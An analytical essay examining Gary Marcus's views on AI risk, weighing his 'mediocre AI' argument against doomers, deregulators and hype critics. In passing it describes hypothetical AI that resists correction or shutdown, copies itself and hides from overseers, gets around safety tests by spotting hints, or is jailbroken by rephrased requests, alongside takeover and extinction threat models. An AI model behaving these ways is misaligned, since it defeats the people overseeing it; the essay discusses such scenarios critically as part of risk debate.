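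Ernest Davis, Marcus's future co-author, made a similar argument against the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Bostrom had argued in *Superintelligence* that an almost omnipotent machine would follow fairly soon after one with human-level intelligence, and that giving it a sense of morality would be very hard. In *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence*, Davis (2014) doubted that morality was especially difficult. He suggested choosing some admirable people who are now dead and telling the machine to do nothing that most of them would have seriously disapproved of. He reasoned that a superintelligence would know what they disapproved of because it would have read their biographies.

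The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the dangers of superintelligence, replied in *Davis on AI capability and motivation* that Davis had exaggerated Bostrom's claims. Bostrom, it said, had never called it easy to build a generally intelligent machine, or claimed that intelligence could make one omnipotent. But the bigger disagreement is about motivation. A machine might know what Gandhi would think without caring, just as a con man knows what his victims would disapprove of and does it anyway.

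In *Rebooting AI*, Marcus and Davis mostly treated runaway goals as a failure of understanding. They told InfoQ that a machine working to enrich its owner has to grasp that hacking into bank accounts and dealing drugs are off limits. They were fairly relaxed about takeovers. In their chapter on robots, they made fun of the robots of the time for struggling with doorknobs, although one Boston Dynamics robot could already open doors, according to Prometheus Root's summary of the book. The summary also quotes them on Bostrom's best-known example, a machine that is told to make paper clips and turns everything, including people, into them. Their "biggest fear" was instead that "our aspirations for AI will exceed our grasp".

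Marcus and Ernest Davis told InfoQ that their biggest concern was that AI's potential would be wasted, partly because its dangers would frighten people. Seven years later, Marcus was asking the public to boycott generative AI because of its dangers.

*Rebooting AI* already contained the idea behind his later warnings, though. According to Shortform's summary, Marcus and Davis worried less about an evil machine conquering the world than about people handing power to unreliable machines, which would then make idiotic mistakes that no human would make. Companies had mostly used AI for tasks where mistakes did little harm, such as recommending books, and Marcus and Davis warned against using the same methods where mistakes could do serious harm.

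### Mediocre AI with too much access

In March 2023, shortly after OpenAI released GPT-4, Marcus signed the pause letter organised by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks. It included a question about whether people should develop "nonhuman minds" that might eventually outsmart and replace them, which was an odd thing for Marcus to sign. A colleague asked him whether the letter would create unjustified fears that AGI was imminent, and others wondered whether he had changed his mind about LLMs.

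In *AI risk ≠ AGI risk*, Marcus explained that he still thought LLMs had little to do with AGI, and that he did not see machines that rapidly improve themselves as an immediate possibility. In the near term, he was worried about "MAI risk", the risk from mediocre AI that is unreliable but widely used and has access to the outside world. He argued that the critical variable is power rather than intelligence, and that power often comes down to access. As an example, he wrote that "a single idiot with the nuclear codes" could destroy the world.

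Marcus's evidence was that companies were handing out access quickly. Adept, a start-up, had just raised $350 million to let language models operate other software. OpenAI had reported that in a test GPT-4 got a human worker to solve a captcha (a puzzle websites use to keep programs out). Marcus thought criminals could do a lot with a tool like that. A few weeks later he told the Israeli newspaper Calcalist that AutoGPT, in which one bot gets another to write code, was a disaster waiting to happen because the bot writing the code doesn't understand security.

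"Is AI going to kill us all?" Marcus began the post. "I don't know, and you don't either." Geoffrey Hinton had called that outcome "not inconceivable", and Marcus thought the phrase was exactly right, both for his short-term scenarios and for some long-term ones that worry people like Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder. Marcus had used a 1% risk in a tweet as a thought experiment. He said nobody knew the real figure, but that it wasn't zero.

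When Dan Brickley, a Google researcher, asked him to rank AI against other threats, Marcus refused to treat them as competing concerns. Car accidents kill fewer people than cancer, he argued, but nobody concludes that we should repeal seat belt laws.

Two months later he did not sign the technology leaders' one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction. He told AFP, in *Human extinction threat 'overblown' says AI sage Marcus* (2023), that the existential threats might be overblown, at least for now, because the scenarios were not very concrete. In the same interview he gave a more concrete scenario of his own, in which someone uses AI to manipulate the markets, Americans wrongly blame Russia, and the two countries escalate to nuclear war. Governments make the worst decisions in this scenario, so the AI doesn't have to outwit anybody.

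### The argument in steps

The argument of the 2023 post, which Marcus repeated in September 2026, goes roughly like this:

1. Systems built on LLMs sometimes go badly wrong, and nobody can predict when.
2. People are giving these systems reach (millions of users) and authority (permission to run code, spend money or change records).
3. Nobody yet knows how to make them dependable.
4. So they can cause serious harm without being generally intelligent.

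Much simpler machines have already been dangerous without any general intelligence. On 26 September 1983, the Soviet Union's early-warning system reported five incoming American missiles, apparently because it had mistaken sunlight on clouds for launches. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, decided that it was a false alarm. In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty software update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, grounding flights and disrupting hospitals. The Soviet system was dangerous because its warnings could have led to a nuclear strike, and CrowdStrike's software was dangerous because it had deep access to so many computers.

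Marcus isn't reassured when AI gets more accurate, and an example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose a company's agents take 20 million consequential actions a day, such as paying invoices and deleting files, and get one in 10,000 wrong. That makes 2,000 mistakes a day. If people catch or can easily undo 99% of them, the other 20 do damage. Now suppose the next model is ten times as accurate, and customers trust it so much that they use it for a billion actions a day. It makes 10,000 mistakes a day, and if people catch or undo the same share, 100 do damage, five times as many as with the less accurate model.

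A hundred botched payments a day is a nuisance, not a catastrophe. For a catastrophe, a single mistake has to be able to do enormous damage. Suppose that $n$ systems control something really dangerous, and that each has a probability $p$ of making a disastrous mistake in a given year. If they fail independently, the chance of at least one disaster that year is

$$1 - (1 - p)^n$$

If 1,000 systems each have a one-in-10,000 chance of causing a disaster in a given year, the chance of at least one disaster is about 9.5% that year and about 63% over ten years. If all 1,000 run on the same model, their failures won't be independent, because whatever causes one to fail may cause the rest to fail too. That could make disasters rarer but much larger.

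The four steps also leave out the people and programs that catch mistakes, and the harm depends heavily on how good those are. Nor do they mention the people the machines replace. If human clerks get one payment in 1,000 wrong, the hypothetical agents in the calculation are an improvement. Marcus's best answer is that an LLM's mistakes are strange. He describes its answers as often "spectacularly correct" and at other times "bafflingly wrong", and an office that has learned to catch tired clerks' mistakes may miss an LLM's.

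Marcus supports the third premise less well than the other two. He cites the companies' own admissions. In September 2026, for example, he quoted a post by Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, who wrote that the company did not yet have a plan "to solve alignment for superintelligence". But Marcus doesn't think superintelligence is close, and a company without such a plan could still know how to make today's agents dependable. His own explanation is more relevant. Axios' *Gary Marcus says LLMs are a "dress rehearsal" for AGI* (2025) quotes him as saying that "you can't really align them", because they lack knowledge of the world. A system that can't reliably tell what would hurt someone can't reliably follow an instruction not to hurt anyone.

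This explains why Marcus, unlike many people who worry about AI, wants machines to understand more. He told the same audience that AGI might deliver the revolution that LLMs had not. Yudkowsky would reply that more understanding makes a machine with the wrong goals more dangerous. Davis and MIRI had much the same disagreement in 2014.

### Why he thinks humanity would survive

In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that engineers train AI systems rather than designing them in detail, so a superintelligent one would end up with goals nobody chose, pursue them at humanity's expense, and win. The physicist Max Tegmark called it the most important book of the decade, while a *New York Times* reviewer likened it to Scientology. Marcus, in *If Anyone Builds It, Does Everybody Die?*, put the truth somewhere in between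 and told his readers neither to panic nor to be dismissive.

Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, told the television journalist Anderson Cooper that the human species might not be here in five years. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) replied on 10 September that Cooper need not worry about that. Marcus presumed that Coxon was relying on something like the argument of Yudkowsky and Soares, whose book he had reviewed for the *Times Literary Supplement* about a year earlier. He still thought well of the book as a call to take AI risk seriously, but he found the part about how AI would kill everyone weak and unconvincing.

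Marcus accepts that machines will presumably become superintelligent eventually, but he doesn't think they are trying to take over the world now or will be soon. He also asks how machines that were trying, and that nobody could unplug, would manage to kill every last person. He thinks they would fail because people live all over the planet, differ genetically and are resilient. If machines attacked, he expects people would fight back and suffer casualties without dying out.

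It would be hard to kill everyone. A disaster that killed all but one person in 10,000 would be by far the worst in history, and it would leave about 800,000 people alive. Genetic diversity can help a population survive, as it did with rabbits in Australia. In 1950 Australian scientists released a virus that at first killed more than 99% of the rabbits it infected, but resistant survivors bred the population back up. Australia still has many rabbits, even after a second virus escaped from a research site in 1995.

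But a superintelligence might be more persistent than the Australian authorities. It could look for the survivors and design something new for each group, or it might not fight a war at all. People have driven many species to extinction unintentionally by clearing the forests they lived in. Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that we don't need to know how the machine would win to predict that it would, just as a beginner playing a chess grandmaster can safely predict the result without knowing the moves. That is a fair reply to the demand for a detailed plan, though it works only if controlling the world is enough like chess. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, considers the book's central thesis unproven, which seems right.

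Marcus's points about dispersal, diversity and resistance are good reasons to think humanity would survive a pandemic or nuclear war that AI helped to cause, but they apply less well to a superintelligence that has all the time it needs. His confidence that humanity will still be here in 2030 therefore depends mostly on his doubts about AI's abilities. If he is wrong about how fast AI is improving, he has less reason to dismiss the risk of extinction.

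### What changed between 2012 and 2026

Marcus still believes that LLMs are not AGI, that the central problem is control, and that extinction is unlikely. But he is much more alarmed than before, mainly because by September 2026 the AI he considered mediocre could use the internet on its own.

He has also become harder on people who predict extinction. In 2023 he found some of their scenarios "not inconceivable", but in 2026 he called them "absurd end-of-the-world fantasies". In *Taming Silicon Valley* he treated talk of doom largely as a sales technique. After reading Coxon and Hubinger, he wrote that there was good reason to think at least some people at AI companies believed it, and he found it terrifying that they carried on anyway.

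This can make him easy to misread. Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* quotes him calling Coxon's account exaggerated on timing but "disconcerting (and plausible)", and concludes that the extinction warning was alarmist but not implausible. But in the quotation, Marcus applies "plausible" to Coxon's description of how people at the two companies think, not to the forecast.

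### Low p(doom), high p(dystopia)

Marcus sums up his position as a low p(doom) and a high p(dystopia). Forecasters also distinguish extinction from lesser disasters, though they are not always as pessimistic as he is about the lesser ones. The Irish Times' *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026) cites a study involving 89 superforecasters, people with unusually good records of prediction. Its estimates were a 2.1% chance that AI causes a catastrophe killing at least 10% of humanity by 2100, and a 0.38% chance that it causes extinction.

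These numbers don't show that Marcus is right to call p(dystopia) high, because he gives no figure and doesn't define dystopia. The examples in his boycott post, such as engineered pathogens, are disasters rather than dystopias. He came closer to describing a dystopia when he warned AFP that those better at spreading disinformation would win elections and might then change the rules. In the 2026 post about Cooper, he also called the concentration of power in AI companies highly dangerous in itself.

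The definition of doom matters because many philosophers, following Bostrom, count a permanent dystopia as an existential catastrophe even if nobody dies. By that definition, someone with a high p(dystopia) may also have a high p(doom). Marcus's two statements are consistent if he uses "doom" to mean extinction, as he seems to, or if he expects any dystopia to be temporary.

It is also unclear how anyone arrives at their numbers. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think p(doom) presents vague intuitions as measurements. They argue in Normal Tech's *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* that these estimates, unlike most forecasts policymakers see, don't come from any validated method. The same criticism applies to p(dystopia), though Marcus avoids giving a falsely precise percentage.

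One way to do better is to forecast smaller disasters, because people can check those forecasts. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, describes a project in which AI programs estimate the chance of AI causing various losses, starting at a billion pounds or a thousand lives. They put the chance of AI killing roughly a billion people at under 0.5% by 2030 and under 5% by 2050. Harford doesn't claim much for those figures, but he points out that the smaller losses are observable and that we might learn something from them about the larger ones. Marcus's prediction that OpenAI will cause a major cyber incident by September 2027 is useful for the same reason.

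### What he means by incorrigible AI

Marcus wants to pause "incorrigible AI", by which he means any AI that people cannot trust or align. AI safety researchers already used the word more narrowly. In *Corrigibility* (2015), Soares, Yudkowsky and two colleagues called a system corrigible if it cooperates when its makers try to correct it or shut it down, so an incorrigible system in this sense is one that resists such attempts.

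Marcus's definition of "incorrigible" covers nearly every product built on an LLM, including a chatbot that invents Harry Shearer's birthplace but lets anyone switch it off. That chatbot is corrigible in the older, technical sense, and a pause on systems that resist correction would cover far fewer products. It would cover an agent that follows its first instructions perfectly and then blocks every attempt to change them. Marcus would presumably want to pause that agent too, even though it is reliable, because nobody should trust it.

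Marcus contrasts incorrigible AI with search engines and route planners, which have never hacked a website on their own. He attributes this to their determinism. But nobody gave a route planner the tools to hack a website. By his own reasoning in 2023, that lack of access explains its record at least as well as determinism does. Many recommendation systems also run on neural networks, and they don't hack computers because they can only make recommendations.

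### Which harms the argument covers

The four steps show that Marcus's two beliefs are compatible. A person can think both that LLMs are far from general intelligence and that they could help start a war. The argument may not cover every catastrophe he names, because some of them require a machine to do something difficult correctly.

It best covers accidents, and wars that begin with a false report, which a careless system can easily produce. It applies only partly to deliberate hacking. Suppose a break-in takes 30 steps and an agent gets each one right 90% of the time (these numbers are invented too). It will complete all 30 in only about 4% of attempts. But an attacker can easily make many attempts, and after 100 independent ones the chance of at least one success is about 99%. Real attempts aren't fully independent, and defenders may notice the first few. Still, an attacker can tolerate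 many failures, so an unreliable agent can be dangerous. But the agent must be able to do every step at least some of the time, or it will fail however often it tries.

Retries take longer with engineered pathogens, since one wrong instruction can waste weeks of laboratory work. An AI has to be good at biology to design a working pathogen or guide a beginner through making one. If AI is as unreliable as Marcus says, its unreliability gives some protection.

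Marcus could answer that an AI can be good at one thing and unreliable at another. A model might be good at virology and usually refuse to help a terrorist, but comply when the terrorist rephrases the request. It would then be breaking its makers' rules, and Marcus is right that nobody can fully depend on it to follow them. For four years he has compared such systems to bulls in a china shop, "powerful, but reckless and difficult to control".

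This answer works, but it needs a premise that isn't among the four, namely that the machine is capable enough to help. It also complicates his statement that AI's problem is being too unreliable, not too smart. A model that got better at biology without getting better at refusing would be more dangerous because it was smarter. Marcus's fear of AI-made pathogens therefore depends on AI being, or soon becoming, very good at a difficult science. Because he doubts deep learning, he has less reason than most people to expect that.

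## Critics who say the two halves conflict

Some critics say Marcus contradicts himself. Others say that even if his views are consistent, he makes people less willing to act on his warnings when he persuades them that AI is overrated. Anyone can check the first claim by reading his work, but testing the second would require measuring his effect on readers, which nobody seems to have done.

### People who fear superintelligence

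Liron Shapira (2026), in *Will AI actually destroy humanity*, argued against a series of challengers at a conference in Berkeley that people should fear superintelligence. Shapira, who hosts a debate show on the subject, claimed that superintelligence is coming soon, that nobody will manage to align the first such systems, and that even aligned ones would leave humanity in a deadly situation.

He thinks the danger comes from AI's ability. He compared testing an AI for safety to examining a student who gets top marks by spotting hints in the questions, so the teacher learns nothing about what the student knows. He also expects somebody to release a program that copies itself, gathers resources and hides from the people trying to stop it. The release could be accidental, since some computer viruses have spread much further than their writers intended. A program that keeps losing track of its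 task would be bad at all of this. On this view, the blunders Marcus collects are a sign that people still have some time to prepare, and anyone who says AGI is far off may be encouraging them to waste it.

The neuroscientist Erik Hoel made roughly this criticism of Marcus in 2022, a few months before ChatGPT came out. In The Intrinsic Perspective's *How AI's critics end up serving the AIs*, he picked Marcus as the figurehead of the doubters. Marcus had just dismissed Gato, a DeepMind system that could play Atari games, caption pictures and stack blocks with a robot arm. Hoel granted that such systems were unreliable and didn't understand things the way people do. But he thought it was a mistake to grade them like a person taking an exam, because a program can produce ten answers in a few seconds and one good answer may be enough. He wrote that critics who dwell on the bad answers delay everyone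 from taking AI seriously while the companies keep building it.

Casey Newton, a technology journalist, made the best-known version of the complaint in December 2024, in Platformer's *The phony comforts of AI skepticism*. He had just attended a conference where people who worked on AI seemed far more worried than the critics he read online. He divided the critics into those who think AI "is fake and sucks" and those who think it is "real and dangerous", and he associated Marcus with the first view. Newton admitted that Marcus doesn't exactly say AI is fake, but complained that Marcus's work gives academic respectability to people who do, and who comfort themselves with the thought that AI will soon go away.

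Newton thought they were ignoring harm that was already growing. Amazon's security chief had said that attempted attacks on the company rose from about 100 million a day to 750 million in six or seven months, though the figure doesn't show how many of the attempts involved AI. Newton was happy for people to hope that progress would slow, but he wanted them to plan for a world in which it didn't.

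Marcus replied the next day in *Hard-forked! Casey Newton’s distorted portrait of Gary Marcus and AI skepticism* that Newton had wrongly assumed a stupid or overrated AI can't be dangerous. He wrote that a person can doubt that bigger LLMs will become AGI, or that the companies building them have a sound business, and still consider the tools powerful, untrustworthy and therefore dangerous. He also denied thinking that AI would go away. He expects AGI to arrive eventually, after some new ideas, and LLMs to survive as one tool among many.

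Marcus agreed with Newton about planning. He wrote that he would bet a lot on LLMs having reached diminishing returns, but "I wouldn't bet the entire species on it". He argued that governments should start preparing immediately if there was even a 5% chance that he was wrong, partly because a global treaty tends to take about ten years.

That is a good answer to the charge of contradiction, because Marcus's case for regulation doesn't depend on his being right about AGI, and he had said so in public. Other writers also thought Newton had defined his two camps badly. In *Weighing in on Casey Newton's "AI is fake and sucks" debate*, Karpf summed up his position as "AI is real, but the hype is manufactured", which fits neither camp. Riley (2024), in *Who and What comprise AI Skepticism?*, thought Newton was wrong about both who the sceptics are and what they believe.

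The complaint about complacent readers is harder to dismiss. Marcus compared it to pointing out that some murderers probably like Taylor Swift's music. That is a fair reply to Newton, who didn't name anyone who had taken comfort from Marcus. But at least one influential person has taken comfort from slow progress. In August 2025 David Sacks, who was advising Trump on AI, posted that the "doomer narratives" had been wrong, because no company's model had gained a runaway lead by improving itself. Newton and Marcus had both written that they didn't want Sacks in charge of regulating AI.

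Sacks didn't cite Marcus, and his post can support either side. Newton could say that a powerful official had heard that AGI wasn't near and become less worried. Marcus could say that Sacks's argument was easy to make only because other people had made dramatic forecasts.

### The own goal

"Doomers" is the usual, sometimes unfriendly, nickname for people who think AI may well kill everyone. In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity* (March 2026), Marcus accused them of bringing about what they had wanted to prevent. He argued that although they had hoped to slow AI down, they gave the companies free publicity by announcing that LLMs would soon change the world, and investors paid for a promise of AGI that nobody has kept.

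Marcus thought governments had believed the promise too. Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had refused to let the Pentagon use his company's AI for mass surveillance or for drones without a human in the loop. Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, turned to Altman, who signed a contract that Marcus called weak and full of loopholes. Marcus suggested that Hegseth was so aggressive "perhaps in part" because he had heard that the technology was vital to the nation. Marcus feared that armed forces would now use unreliable AI in war and accidentally escalate a conflict.

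Marcus took part of this argument from Casey Mock, another newsletter writer, who thought doomers had treated politicians like pieces in a game, expecting them to respond sensibly to a careful argument. Marcus repeated his complaint that doomers' predictions take attention away from present harms, and added that if the predictions keep failing, nobody will listen when real AGI arrives.

In September Marcus wrote more bluntly that the net effect of a decade of such talk was to make the AI companies richer and more powerful, and that venture capitalists "toss in billions more" every time a doomer screams. He estimated that the doomers had raised close to a billion dollars, or more, and said none of the safety research they sponsored had produced a working solution to the core problem.

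Marcus offers little evidence that warnings about AI bring AI companies money. Altman supplied some in February 2023, when he posted that Eliezer Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to accelerate AGI. He credited Yudkowsky with getting many people interested in AGI, helping DeepMind find funding and influencing the decision to start OpenAI. Altman was probably teasing him, but the part about DeepMind is well documented. Its founders met Peter Thiel, one of their first big investors, through a conference that Yudkowsky's institute had helped to organise.

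That was in 2010, when hardly anyone would invest in AGI and one introduction could matter a lot. It doesn't show that warnings were still attracting investment fifteen years later. ChatGPT had 300 million weekly users by December 2024, as Platformer reported, so investors had another reason to be interested. The Pentagon may also have wanted Anthropic's AI because its staff found it useful.

Noah Smith, an economics blogger, supports a different part of the charge. He has come to think that AI will inevitably disempower humanity, but he told Shapira that the doomers' record of getting safety policies adopted was "nil", because they talk to politicians as if they were arguing on an internet forum. He added that this approach "anti-works".

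"Nil" is too harsh. Britain set up what is now its AI Security Institute in 2023, amid the warnings about extreme risks that Marcus complains about. Its researchers later helped produce the persuasion study that supports one of his fears. California's SB 53, which also deals mainly with catastrophic risks, is one of the few American laws that do some of what he asks for.

The events of autumn 2026 also count against the own-goal theory. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports that in November Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, announced that "superintelligence is arriving". Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic congresswoman, asked how many more engineers would have to warn Congress before it acted. She called for a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence, and Senator Bernie Sanders also cited the scientists' fears. Although a social media post is far from a law,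 warnings of imminent superintelligence led these politicians to ask for something fairly close to the pause Marcus had wanted since September.

Marcus also applies a stricter standard to the doomers than to himself. In 2024 he refused to take responsibility for what other people might do with his views, but in 2026 he held doomers responsible for what investors and Hegseth had done with theirs. He lists the 2023 "Pause letter", which he had signed, among the doomers' publicity successes. If writers are responsible for the predictable effects of what they publish, Marcus should have answered Newton's complaint about him with more than a joke. If they aren't, the doomers aren't to blame for most of what the own-goal essay describes.

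### Crying wolf, and how soon is soon

Some of the people Marcus criticises have an answer to his worry about crying wolf. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, warned late in 2026 against treating predictions as assurances. He thought there was a real chance of passing a point of no return in 2027, but also that people should be prepared for things to look mostly normal in 2029. If 2027 was quiet, he wrote, people like him should lose a little credibility. He compared their position to Nate Silver's in the 2016 election. Silver gave Trump a real chance while others were 99% sure Clinton would win, and a Clinton victory would hardly have discredited him.

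Whether this works depends on how confident the prediction was. Hubinger, the Anthropic researcher, put the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years at more than 10%. Suppose you start out equally inclined to believe someone who says 10% and someone who says 0.1%. If everybody is still alive ten years later, Bayes' rule gives your new confidence in the person who said 10%:

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.9}{0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.999} \approx 0.47$$

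Your confidence falls only from 50% to 47%. If one person instead gave an 80% chance of AGI by the end of 2027 and another gave 5%, and 2028 arrived without AGI, the same calculation would cut your confidence in the first person from 50% to about 17%. So Mowshowitz is right about cautious forecasts and Marcus about confident ones. Marcus also worries that the public may remember a headline about the end of the decade and forget the percentage attached to it.

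The two sides are closer on dates than the argument suggests. The own-goal essay ends with a note that Marcus is no doomer but wants society to work much harder on AI safety, because "even if we have 10-20 years, it's not a lot". Counting from 2026, that means 2036 to 2046. When a challenger asked Shapira what he meant by "soon", he said he would still call superintelligence by 2050 "pretty soon" and didn't find it interesting to argue over a few years.

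The date when AI surpasses human intelligence may not matter much to the argument for worrying, either. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, a reply to the psychologist who supervised Marcus's doctorate, Alexander wrote that his case for worrying requires only that each generation of AI be more intelligent than the last, so that AI will at some point exceed human intelligence. Marcus accepts that it probably will. He and Shapira disagree much more about what would happen next. Metacast's *Gary Marcus vs. Liron Shapira* (2025) lists their two-hour debate in May 2025, which covered whether p(doom) is about 50% or under 1%.

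Marcus and the doomers could therefore agree on starting a treaty now, but Shapira doubts that warnings from either of them will be enough. When one challenger suggested that people would hear about the danger, behave sensibly and slow down, Shapira replied that "humanity is generally insane".

### Opponents of strict regulation

Critics who want less regulation can also use Marcus's doubts against him. If AI is as limited as he says, strict rules might cost a lot and prevent little harm.

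Michael Rosen's review in the Washington Free Beacon comes close to this argument. Rosen agrees with a line from *Taming Silicon Valley*, "AI is almost always harder than people think", but wishes Marcus had been as humble about AI policy. An expert who has watched so many confident plans for AI fail might expect a confident plan for governing it to fail too. Rosen thinks people should respond to flawed tools by building better ones.

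His main example is Google's Gemini, which in early 2024 drew Black founding fathers and put women on the Apollo 11 mission. Marcus took this as a sign that nobody knows how to make reliable guardrails. Rosen replied that Google's programmers had chosen a foolish guardrail for political reasons, and that Google then fixed the problem by changing it.

Rosen and Marcus both have a point. Google said it had tuned Gemini to show a range of people and had failed to allow for requests where a range made no sense. That was a human decision, as Rosen says. But a human illustrator given the same instruction would have known not to apply it to George Washington, and Marcus says machines lack this kind of knowledge. Google also stopped Gemini from drawing people at all and took about six months to start bringing the feature back.

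Marcus doesn't seem to have answered Rosen directly. In *Will Generative AI do more harm than good?* (2026), he went through his list of harms again and added the wave of hacking that some people called "Black October". He conceded that the effects on employment had been milder than some had expected. With this list he responds to the claim that the harms are overstated, but not yet to the claim that the rules would cost too much.

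The argument about cost is easier to judge when written out. Roughly, a rule is worth having if

$$rH > C + dB$$

Here $H$ is the harm AI would do each year without the rule, and $r$ is the share of that harm the rule prevents. $C$ is what it costs to run and obey the rule, $B$ is the yearly benefit of AI, and $d$ is the share of that benefit people lose through delays and cancelled products. If AI is limited, $B$ is smaller, so people lose less from delays. But the critics' argument works only if $H$ is smaller too. That might be true for engineered pathogens, which take scientific skill to make, but even a limited AI can make fake nudes of a classmate. So the limits of AI are not a general argument against regulating it.

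Marcus's doubts about AI's abilities even weaken a common argument against regulation. *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence*, published in *Persuasion* in July 2026, warns that hampering AI might deprive people of the tools they need to design a universal vaccine or deal with runaway climate change. That would be a serious loss if AI is likely to do such things. But it is difficult for an opponent of regulation to argue that the same system is both too feeble to need rules and too valuable to delay. The article doesn't try to argue both. It supports testing and approving the more powerful systems, with procedures that keep costs down, which is fairly close to what Marcus asked the Senate for.

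Rosen's argument that rules can protect big companies from small ones is stronger, but it applies to some of Marcus's proposals more than others. Marcus's safety review is for products that would reach something like a hundred million people, so a start-up could usually ignore it. His demand that companies license their training data would be harder on small companies. A company with ten employees couldn't pay what OpenAI agreed to pay News Corp for its journalism, a reported $250 million or so over five years.

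Rosen would rather leave the rules to industry associations. He says their guidelines can be enforceable, and some are. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private body, supervises American stockbrokers and can ban them from the business. But federal law requires most brokers to belong to it, and a government agency oversees it. If Rosen means an association like this, he and Marcus disagree less than the review suggests. If he means one that a company can leave when the rules become inconvenient, Marcus's objection to self-regulation applies.

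### Whom the rules would serve

Jeremy Ray Jewell also opposes Marcus's rules, but because he thinks they would in practice take even more power away from ordinary people, not because he is defending free markets. Marcus calls the companies' use of other people's work a "land grab" for intellectual property. Jewell likes the comparison but doubts that the previous owners deserve much sympathy, since a small number of very rich people had been collecting copyrights for decades under laws written for their benefit. He thinks Marcus is asking the public to side with one group of billionaires against another.

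Jewell appeals to a principle, usually credited to John Locke, that someone may take land from the commons if they leave "enough and as good" for everybody else. He thinks applying this to AI would mean giving everyone the education to use code, real access to training data and a say in where the data comes from. A licensing market would let the companies that can afford data buy it from the companies that own it, but would do none of these things.

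Jewell also thinks the moral appeal will backfire with a public that itself pirates software. He expects real regulation to be malformed, like the hands with fused fingers in early AI pictures, because the people writing it won't understand its purpose.

This complaint is entirely about political effects. Jewell grants that Marcus's solutions "don't even sound that bad" and never says that they contradict his doubts about AI. It is a good objection to data rights, since News Corp is likely to gain more from licensing than a freelance illustrator. It is a poor objection to most of the other demands. For example, a rejected job applicant gains from an audit of the program that rejected her even if she owns no copyrights. Marcus doesn't appear to have replied to Jewell either, but he could fairly ask how leaving the companies alone would give ordinary people more power.

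### Critics of hype

In 2021 Lee Vinsel, a historian of technology, coined the word "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts a company's boasts and turns them into warnings. When a seller says that a product will transform the world and a critic warns that the change will be terrible, both are telling the public that the product is extraordinarily powerful.

Many people said this about the extinction warnings of September 2026. Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* argues that the industry has spent years cultivating a myth of brilliant men whose inventions no one else can understand, and that arguing over whether the risk is 5% or 10% already concedes too much. It cites Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, who complains that the press listens with wonder to anyone inside the industry, optimist or pessimist, and puts everyone else in a "sceptics box". Paris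 Marx's *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World* goes further, saying in its subtitle that the industry wants this "so it can fill its pockets".

TechCentral.ie's *AI doom threats obscure the reality of our hacky computer systems* makes the technical argument that an LLM can't decide to wipe out humanity because it has no mind, memory or model of the world. It accepts that people might use AI to build terrible weapons, but says the people would then be the problem. Meanwhile, it argues, nobody pays attention to wasted resources, lost jobs and the concentration of wealth among a few people.

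Marcus agrees with much of this. Futurism's *AI Expert Says It's Time to Stop Freaking Out About AI* describes an article in which he suggested that executives who talk about AGI and mass unemployment may just want to drive up the value of their companies. He pointed out that Amodei kept warning of lost jobs while Anthropic's own researchers had found no systematic rise in unemployment among the workers most exposed to AI. He thought some companies were using AI as an excuse for layoffs they would have made anyway. In CGTN's *ChatGPT's human extinction threat 'overblown'* (2023), he asked why people who said AI might end humanity were working on it if they really believed that.

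The critics of AI hype generally like Marcus in return. When Newton attacked him in 2024, Marx defended the sceptics in Disconnect's *Dismissing critics has “real and dangerous” consequences* and complained that the industry cultivates critics of its own who obscure the root of the problem.

Since reading Coxon and Hubinger, Marcus no longer thinks the fear of AI is just a sales pitch. Coxon had written that "this is not a marketing stunt" and that executives tend to sound calmer in public than in private. Josh Marshall's site Talking Points Memo similarly said that when mostly left-leaning critics reflexively called the warnings a scare tactic, their reaction fitted too neatly with what they already believed.

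Marx's claim about motives doesn't seem to explain Coxon well, since he had just given up his job, but *Prospect* makes room for sincerity by saying that the industry has come to believe its own myth. Sincere warnings can still promote AI, but the critics need to show that talk of danger helps to sell it. The best evidence may be Safe Superintelligence, a company that Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, started in 2024. It raised $1 billion within a few months and another $2 billion the next year, with no product. Its name suggests to investors that the technology will be enormously powerful and could be unsafe. Still, they were surely paying for the superintelligence, and might have paid as much without the reminder of danger. A warning that leads a member of Congress to demand a ban on a company's product also puts that company's business at risk.

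Marcus also disagrees with some hype critics about AGI. He expects it to arrive and wants governments to prepare, whereas the argument in *TechCentral.ie* implies there will be no AGI to prepare for. He can agree with these critics that talk of doom sells and still think they worry too little about what comes after LLMs.

Most of Marcus's warnings are poor advertising for AI because he says it doesn't work properly, for example that chatbots invent court cases. His warnings about engineered pathogens are closer to criti-hype, since they imply that AI has a scientific skill any company would be proud of. *Taming Silicon Valley* also calls generative AI "the machine guns (or nukes) of disinformation", a phrase that Rosen picked out and that might appeal to a company selling political advertising. A general who hears from Marcus that AI could help to start wars and create plagues may conclude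 that his country needs to have it first, which is how Marcus thinks Hegseth reacted to the doomers.

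## Whether AI progress has refuted his doubts

Marcus's Nautilus essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (2022) came out eight months before ChatGPT and a year before GPT-4. People have quoted the title back at him after nearly every new model since. If the title means that systems built on deep learning were about to stop improving, it was wrong.

In the text itself, Marcus wrote more cautiously that the field "may already be running into scaling limits", because DeepMind and Google had found that larger language models became more fluent without becoming more trustworthy. One of his examples was GPT-3, then OpenAI's best-known model. He gave it a story about a thirsty person who had absent-mindedly poured a teaspoon of grape juice into a glass of cranberry juice, and it continued with "drink it. You are now dead."

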